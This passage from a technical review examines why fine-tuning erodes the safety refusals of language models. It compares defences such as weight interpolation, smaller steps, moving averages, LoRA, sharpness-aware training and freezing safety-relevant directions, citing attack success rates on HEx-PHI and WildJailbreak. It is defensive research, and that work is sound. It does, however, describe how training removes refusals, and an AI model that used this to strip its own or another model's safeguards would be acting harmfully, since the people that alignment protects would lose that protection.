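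The calculation assumes an exact safety gradient and plain gradient steps. With a handful of safety examples, it limits the loss on those examples but not necessarily on other harmful requests. SafeGrad's experiments also used AdamW, which rescales each weight's step after the projection, so the step may no longer be at right angles to the safety gradient. Projecting the AdamW step instead of the gradient would remove this error.

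## Do model averaging, smaller steps and restricted updates preserve safety?

Control variates and projection need safety data, or gradients computed from it, throughout training. Many people who fine-tune a model have neither. Some simpler corrections need little more than the aligned checkpoint: averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning, taking smaller steps, or limiting how the weights can change.

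### Task arithmetic as one round of FedAvg

Task arithmetic edits a model by adding and subtracting weight changes. A developer fine-tunes copies of one starting model on T different tasks and subtracts the starting weights from each result to get a task vector, τ. The merged model is

w = w_0 + λ(τ_1 + … + τ_T)

where λ sets how far to move. Subtracting a task vector is meant to remove what its data taught.

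Tao, Mason and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Task Arithmetic Through The Lens Of One-Shot Federated Learning* that this formula is FedAvg stopped after one round. Each task is a client, and λ = 1/T gives the ordinary average. The match is exact for adding task vectors, but subtracting them has no federated counterpart because FedAvg never gives a client a negative weight.

The theory for a single round is discouraging. For convex losses and exact gradients, the worst-case error is of the order of

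βD² + (βζ_*²D⁴)^(1/3)

where β is the largest curvature, D the distance from the starting point to the shared optimum, and ζ_* the dissimilarity at that optimum. More local training shrinks neither term. The second is the cost of data heterogeneity, meaning tasks that pull in different directions. The first is there even if the tasks agree, and only more rounds would reduce it. In fact, a loss with curvature of at most β can't start more than ½βD² above its minimum, so the bound doesn't guarantee that merging improves on the starting model at all.

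A separate problem arises when some clients take more or larger training steps, because the merged model is then skewed towards their tasks. This is the objective inconsistency described earlier for FedAvg. Tao and colleagues merged eight versions of CLIP, an image model, each fine-tuned on a different task. The merged model kept 77.3% of the separate models' accuracy on average when every task used the same training settings, but 67.3% when the settings varied by task.

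### Averaging the aligned and fine-tuned weights

The version that matters most for safety uses a single task vector. If w_U is the fine-tuned model, the provider releases

(1 − λ)w_0 + λw_U

In federated learning terms, this is one round with two clients, where the safety client is already at its optimum and returns w_0 unchanged. When λ = ½, it is plain FedAvg.

A short calculation shows why interpolation might work well. Suppose both losses are quadratic, the safety loss is lowest at w_0, and the user's training has converged. Interpolation then keeps λ² of the rise in safety loss and 1 − (1 − λ)² of the improvement on the user's task. Halfway between the two models, it keeps a quarter of the rise and three-quarters of the improvement, whatever the curvatures are. The effect on refusals could be larger. In the earlier sketch of refusal margins, 20 steps of training raised attack success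 to 82%. If the margins change in proportion to the weights, moving the weights halfway back to w_0 would lower it to 14%.

In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) tested interpolation on three models and four benign tasks. They fine-tuned with LoRA, averaged the results over three seeds, and chose λ by the model's score on held-out task data. The table shows attack success rates on HEx-PHI for two of the models, measured with the WildGuard classifier.

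| Task | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | Llama-3-8B, merged | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Qwen2.5-7B, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 12.4% | 6.4% | 17.9% | 12.3% |
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 4.1% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Writing code | 11.7% | 4.3% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Using software tools | 3.5% | 2.4% | 8.1% | 9.4% |

Before fine-tuning, the rates were 1.2% for Llama and 9.1% for Qwen. Merging therefore reversed most of the largest safety loss, and the task score rose slightly in seven of the eight cases. Fine-tuning often reduced Qwen's safety only slightly, so merging had little to restore. The rate for the third model, Gemma-2-2B, never exceeded 5.8% after plain fine-tuning.

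The medical result may be partly luck. Two more elaborate merging methods, SLERP and DARE, left Llama's attack success rate at about 24% on the same task. Farn and colleagues chose λ for each method without considering safety, so the results may differ mainly because of the λ values chosen. A provider could instead choose λ by testing a few values on harmful requests, which requires no training.

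Their weight decay baseline also suggests that the results are noisy. Weight decay shrinks the LoRA matrices at every step, which pulls the model back towards w_0. At their learning rate, even the strongest setting would shrink the matrices by at most 2.5% over 500 steps, which shouldn't have much effect in either direction. Yet after training on reasoning, Llama's attack success rate was 30.7% with weight decay and 12.4% without it.

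Interpolation also ignores the path that training took. In the two-weight example, the path for dataset C bends towards the sharp axis only later in training, but the straight line from w_0 to the finished weights points partly along that axis from the start. If the safety loss may rise by at most 0.55, the model learns 28% of dataset C with interpolation, 62% with early stopping and 78% with EWC's curvature penalty.

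Task arithmetic with a separate safety vector has had mixed results. RESTA, one such method, makes a harmful version of the aligned model, takes the difference between the two as a safety vector, and adds it to the fine-tuned model. Kim and colleagues, who proposed rotating a model's coordinates before freezing some of them, tested RESTA on six models fine-tuned on maths. It reduced attack success from 20.8% to 10.6% for Llama-2-7B-Chat but made no real difference for the 13B version. For Gemma-2-9B, it reduced attack success by less than one percentage point and maths accuracy by 12 percentage points.

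### What federated theory says about step size

In the FedAvg bound by Karimireddy and colleagues, the permitted steps get smaller as the relative dissimilarity B grows. But at an aligned checkpoint where the safety gradient is zero, B is the same for every user dataset, so the bound gives the same limit for harmless and damaging data.

The limit is also very strict. When the largest curvature is 100, as in the two-weight example, it allows a total training time of only about t = 0.0006 per round, which is enough to learn roughly 0.1% of dataset B. Federated training makes up for this by running many rounds. Ordinary fine-tuning never returns to the safety client, so the theorem doesn't explain why small steps should make fine-tuning safe.

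Wang, Liu and colleagues proposed FedNova to fix objective inconsistency by correcting for unequal amounts of training. It divides each client's weight change by the number of steps the client took, then multiplies by the average number of steps. If learning rates also vary, larger steps add more to the count. In the test with eight image tasks, FedNova recovered 2.2 of the 10 points lost to unequal training. It beat plain task arithmetic in 64% of 247 combinations of tasks.

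With one safety client that doesn't move, FedNova only rescales the user's weight change, which is equivalent to interpolation with a λ that shrinks as the user trains for longer. Under the quadratic approximation, early damage grows with λ²K², so this would keep the damage about the same for short and long runs, but it would also undo what the model had learned from the longer training.

### How much do ordinary training settings matter?

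Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training settings often cause the safety erosion that others attribute to benign data. (A different team rotated the coordinates.) They varied the learning rate, the batch size and gradient accumulation, which adds up gradients from several batches before each step and so acts like a larger batch. They also ran more epochs to make up for slower learning.

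Their second method keeps an exponential moving average of the weights during training. The table shows attack success rates on direct harmful requests.

| Model and user data | Default settings | Best settings | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 16.0% | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 18.5% | 8.1% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Dolly | 63.5% | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Phi-3 (3B), Dolly | 49.0% | 18.3% | 1.5% |

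For Llama, these figures count any response without a refusal phrase as a success, but a language-model judge ranked the three methods in the same order. The best settings did not clearly reduce performance. On MT-Bench, which scores general answers from 1 to 10, the score of the Llama model trained on Dolly rose from 4.46 to 4.89, while that of the one trained on Alpaca fell from 4.98 to 4.67. The protection was much weaker against the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, where 49% to 67% still succeeded with the best settings and 37% to 71% with the moving average.

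Smaller steps could help in two ways. One is simply less movement: at a fixed number of epochs, doubling the batch size halves the number of steps. The other is less noise. Let C be the covariance of the gradients on single user examples and b the batch size. Over a total training time t, random batches add an expected damage of about

½(ηt/b) × trace(H_S C)

which is largest when the gradients vary most in the directions where the safety loss is sharp. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps halves this term. It leaves the steady part of the damage, ½t² g_UᵀH_S g_U, unchanged. The experiments by Kim and colleagues don't separate the two effects, so it is unclear how much protection would remain if every run moved the weights equally far.

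Settings alone can't explain the results, because the data matter too. Fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Orca, another instruction dataset, gave an attack success rate of zero, and fine-tuning on 50,000 gave 0.2%.

Less training is not always safer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used LoRA to train four models on tasks with checkable answers and tested them after each of five epochs. Harmful responses generally became more common in the first two epochs and then rarer, while task accuracy kept rising. By the last epoch, both 8B models were about as safe as before fine-tuning. A provider that stopped early to protect safety might have released a model that was both less safe and less accurate than one trained for all five epochs.

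### What did the moving average do?

The moving average gave the best results, but the published formula doesn't explain them. At each step it is

average ← η × average + (1 − η) × current weights

where η is now the weight on the old average, not the learning rate. The result of 2.7% corresponds to η = 0.25 in the paper's comparison of settings. With that value, the aligned checkpoint's share of the average falls below one in a million after ten steps. The average is then almost identical to the latest weights, so it should be almost equally unsafe.

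Even if training continues from the average instead of from the latest weights, each step would be only 25% shorter, which is also too small a change to explain the result.

Another possibility is that each step mixes in the original weights, as some of the paper's descriptions suggest. A model taking equal steps in one direction could then never get more than three steps from w_0, so the averaging would act as a very strong proximal term. This would also explain why averaging only every five or ten steps left attack success at about 12%. But a very strong pull should also keep general performance close to the original model's, and the MT-Bench score fell to 3.29 when η was 0.4. The method needs a replication that states which weights are averaged.

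Kim and colleagues also tested two of the corrections from earlier sections on benign data. Penalizing all weight changes equally lowered attack success only from 16.0% to 14.4% on Dolly and not at all on Alpaca. A-GEM, a method related to SafeGrad, stops the user's gradient from conflicting with the average gradient on stored safety examples. It lowered attack success to 0.6% on Dolly and 2.3% on Alpaca, which is stronger evidence for projection under benign fine-tuning than SafeGrad's own tests provide. However, it also reduced general performance, from 4.46 to 3.81 on Dolly.

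### Restricting and flattening the update

LoRA limits the form of the weight change. In place of each weight matrix W, the model uses

W + sBA

where A and B are the small trained matrices and s is a fixed scale. Guo and colleagues gave B 32 columns and A 32 rows. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, this means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the aligned checkpoint.

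If G is the gradient for the full matrix, the first step of plain gradient descent changes the matrix by −ηs²GAᵀA, where η is again the learning rate. Since A starts out random, the step keeps only the part of G that lies along 32 random directions in the 4,096-dimensional input space. This removes most of the movement in directions that matter for safety, but also most of the movement needed for the user's task. LoRA users usually compensate with a higher learning rate.

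Sharpness-aware training tries to find weights around which the loss is flat. At each step, it moves a short distance a in the direction that raises the user loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights:

w ← w − η∇f_U(w + a∇f_U(w)/‖∇f_U(w)‖)

Guo and colleagues used an adaptive version, ASAM, which adjusts the distance according to the size of each weight. ASAM takes two gradient computations per step. The table shows attack success on HEx-PHI after training on Alpaca, with MMLU scores in brackets.

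| Model and method | 100 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 75.4% (55.0%) | 71.2% (28.0%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 2.4% (68.2%) | 44.8% (65.3%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ASAM | 63.3% (59.6%) | 68.5% (35.9%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning | 63.6% (69.7%) | 57.9% (50.6%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 4.5% (74.2%) | 9.1% (71.7%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ASAM | 32.7% (73.3%) | 60.3% (61.9%) |

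LoRA clearly does best, but the methods used different learning rates and batch sizes. On 100 examples, full fine-tuning took 25 steps, LoRA about 20 and ASAM 50, so the figures probably understate what ASAM can do. The study also doesn't measure how well each model learned from Alpaca. A LoRA model that had learned almost nothing in 20 steps would also keep its refusals and its MMLU score. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should compare methods at the same task performance, and note that Alpaca has no standard measure of it.

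ASAM's weak results are unsurprising, because it flattens the user's loss and not the safety loss. In the two-weight example, datasets A and B have user losses of the same shape. The basic version of sharpness-aware training would not change the direction of any step on either dataset, and B would still do a hundred times as much damage as A.

### Why protection fades with more data

Guo and colleagues suggest that both methods prevent the sharp early changes near the model's output that disrupt refusals, but that smaller changes accumulate over longer runs and eventually disrupt refusals too. They also suggest general forgetting as a cause, since MMLU scores fall as well.

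General forgetting explains the results for full fine-tuning and ASAM better than those for LoRA. When the number of examples increased from 100 to 5,000, LoRA's attack success on Llama rose by 42 points, while its MMLU score fell by only 3. A simpler explanation is that LoRA restricts the form of the weight change but not its size. The number of steps grew from about 20 to nearly 800, and nothing pulls the weights back toward their original values. Even if each step moves the weights only slightly in a safety-sensitive direction, these movements can add up, much as a lower learning rate in the one-weight example delayed the damage without preventing it.

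Farn and colleagues' results on medical models support this. They also used LoRA, with an even smaller rank of 8, and Llama's attack success rate still reached 38.9% after 500 steps. LoRA and interpolation can work together, since LoRA slows the movement and interpolation reverses part of it.

Extra safety training before fine-tuning did not make LoRA's protection more reliable. Guo and colleagues repeated the test on their Llama model after training it on 256 extra safety examples. LoRA fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the attack success rate from zero to 24.5%, ten times the rate for the original model after the same fine-tuning.

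### Freezing the directions that matter for safety

A restriction could protect safety for longer if it blocked the right directions. Kim and colleagues' WSR-Tune collects the activations entering each layer while the model reads harmful requests paired with refusals. It then rotates the coordinates of the layer's weights to match the main directions of those activations, freezes the 10% of coordinates with the largest gradients on safety data, and trains the rest. It needs the safety data only once, before fine-tuning.

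After training on maths problems, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 6.9% with WSR-Tune and 20.8% with plain fine-tuning, averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak. WSR-Tune also lowered maths accuracy from 41.2% to 39.0%. For the 13B version, it lowered attack success from 10.0% to 1.4% and raised accuracy from 45.9% to 49.6%. The gains were smaller on newer models, where plain fine-tuning did less damage. Attack success fell from 9.3% to 5.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.6% to 2.7% for Qwen2.5-7B.

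The rotation seems to contribute less than the choice of what to freeze. Freezing the most safety-relevant weights in the original coordinates already reduced Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate to 9.2%, with slightly better maths accuracy. Freezing only 1% of the rotated coordinates worked as well as freezing 10%. Safety may depend on very few directions, or some other part of the training procedure may provide the protection, since the learning rate was chosen separately for each method. Training in the rotated coordinates with nothing frozen would help distinguish these explanations.

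Any fixed choice of coordinates also has the same weakness as a fixed projection, because the sensitive directions can change during training. The tests used three epochs on fairly small datasets, so they don't show whether the protection fades as LoRA's does.

### Comparing the corrections

Researchers usually test each defence on their own fine-tuned models, with their own judge. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a software library for comparing defences under the same conditions, and sorts them by what they require. Merging needs only the finished model and reference checkpoints, and takes seconds. Lisa and SafeGrad replace the training procedure, so applying them requires access to the user's data and repeating the fine-tuning.

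The table covers the corrections from this section and the previous two. It shows attack success rates without and with each correction. The rows use different models and tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Correction | What it needs | Safety evidence | Does the federated rationale survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proximal term (FedProx) | Aligned weights | Weak on benign data: 16.0% to 14.4% on Dolly | No. It helps by stopping short of the user's optimum, which is a flaw in federated learning |
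| Lisa | Safety data throughout | 66.0% to 0% on benign maths, with lower accuracy | Partly. The safety client returns, but the theorem needs a very strong penalty |
| EWC, FedCurv | Fisher diagonal from safety data | EWC: 66.0% to 44.8% on benign maths | Yes, while the stored curvature remains accurate |
| FedDyn | Both clients in every round | No direct test | Only if the safety client keeps returning |
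| SCAFFOLD | Regularly updated safety gradients | No test with separate safety and user clients | Only with fresh gradients |
| Gradient projection (SafeGrad, A-GEM) | Safety examples throughout | A-GEM: 16.0% to 0.6% on Dolly | Not a drift correction, but removing conflict works if repeated during training |
| Interpolation | Aligned and fine-tuned weights | 38.9% to 4.1% at best; little change for Qwen | The match with FedAvg is exact, but its one-round bound guarantees nothing useful |
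| FedNova | Step counts and learning rates | No direct test | No. With a safety client that doesn't move, it only changes λ |
| Smaller steps, larger batches | Several trial runs | 16.0% to 4.6% on Dolly | Weakly. The theoretical limit is the same for every dataset |
| LoRA | Nothing extra | 75.4% to 2.4% with 100 examples; 71.2% to 44.8% with 5,000 | Not a drift correction; it slows the movement without bounding it |
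| Sharpness-aware training | Twice the gradient computations | 75.4% to 63.3% with 100 examples; 71.2% to 68.5% with 5,000 | Not a drift correction; it flattens the wrong client's loss |
| Freezing rotated coordinates | Safety data once, before training | 20.8% to 6.9% on benign maths | Not a drift correction, but it protects sensitive directions much as EWC does |
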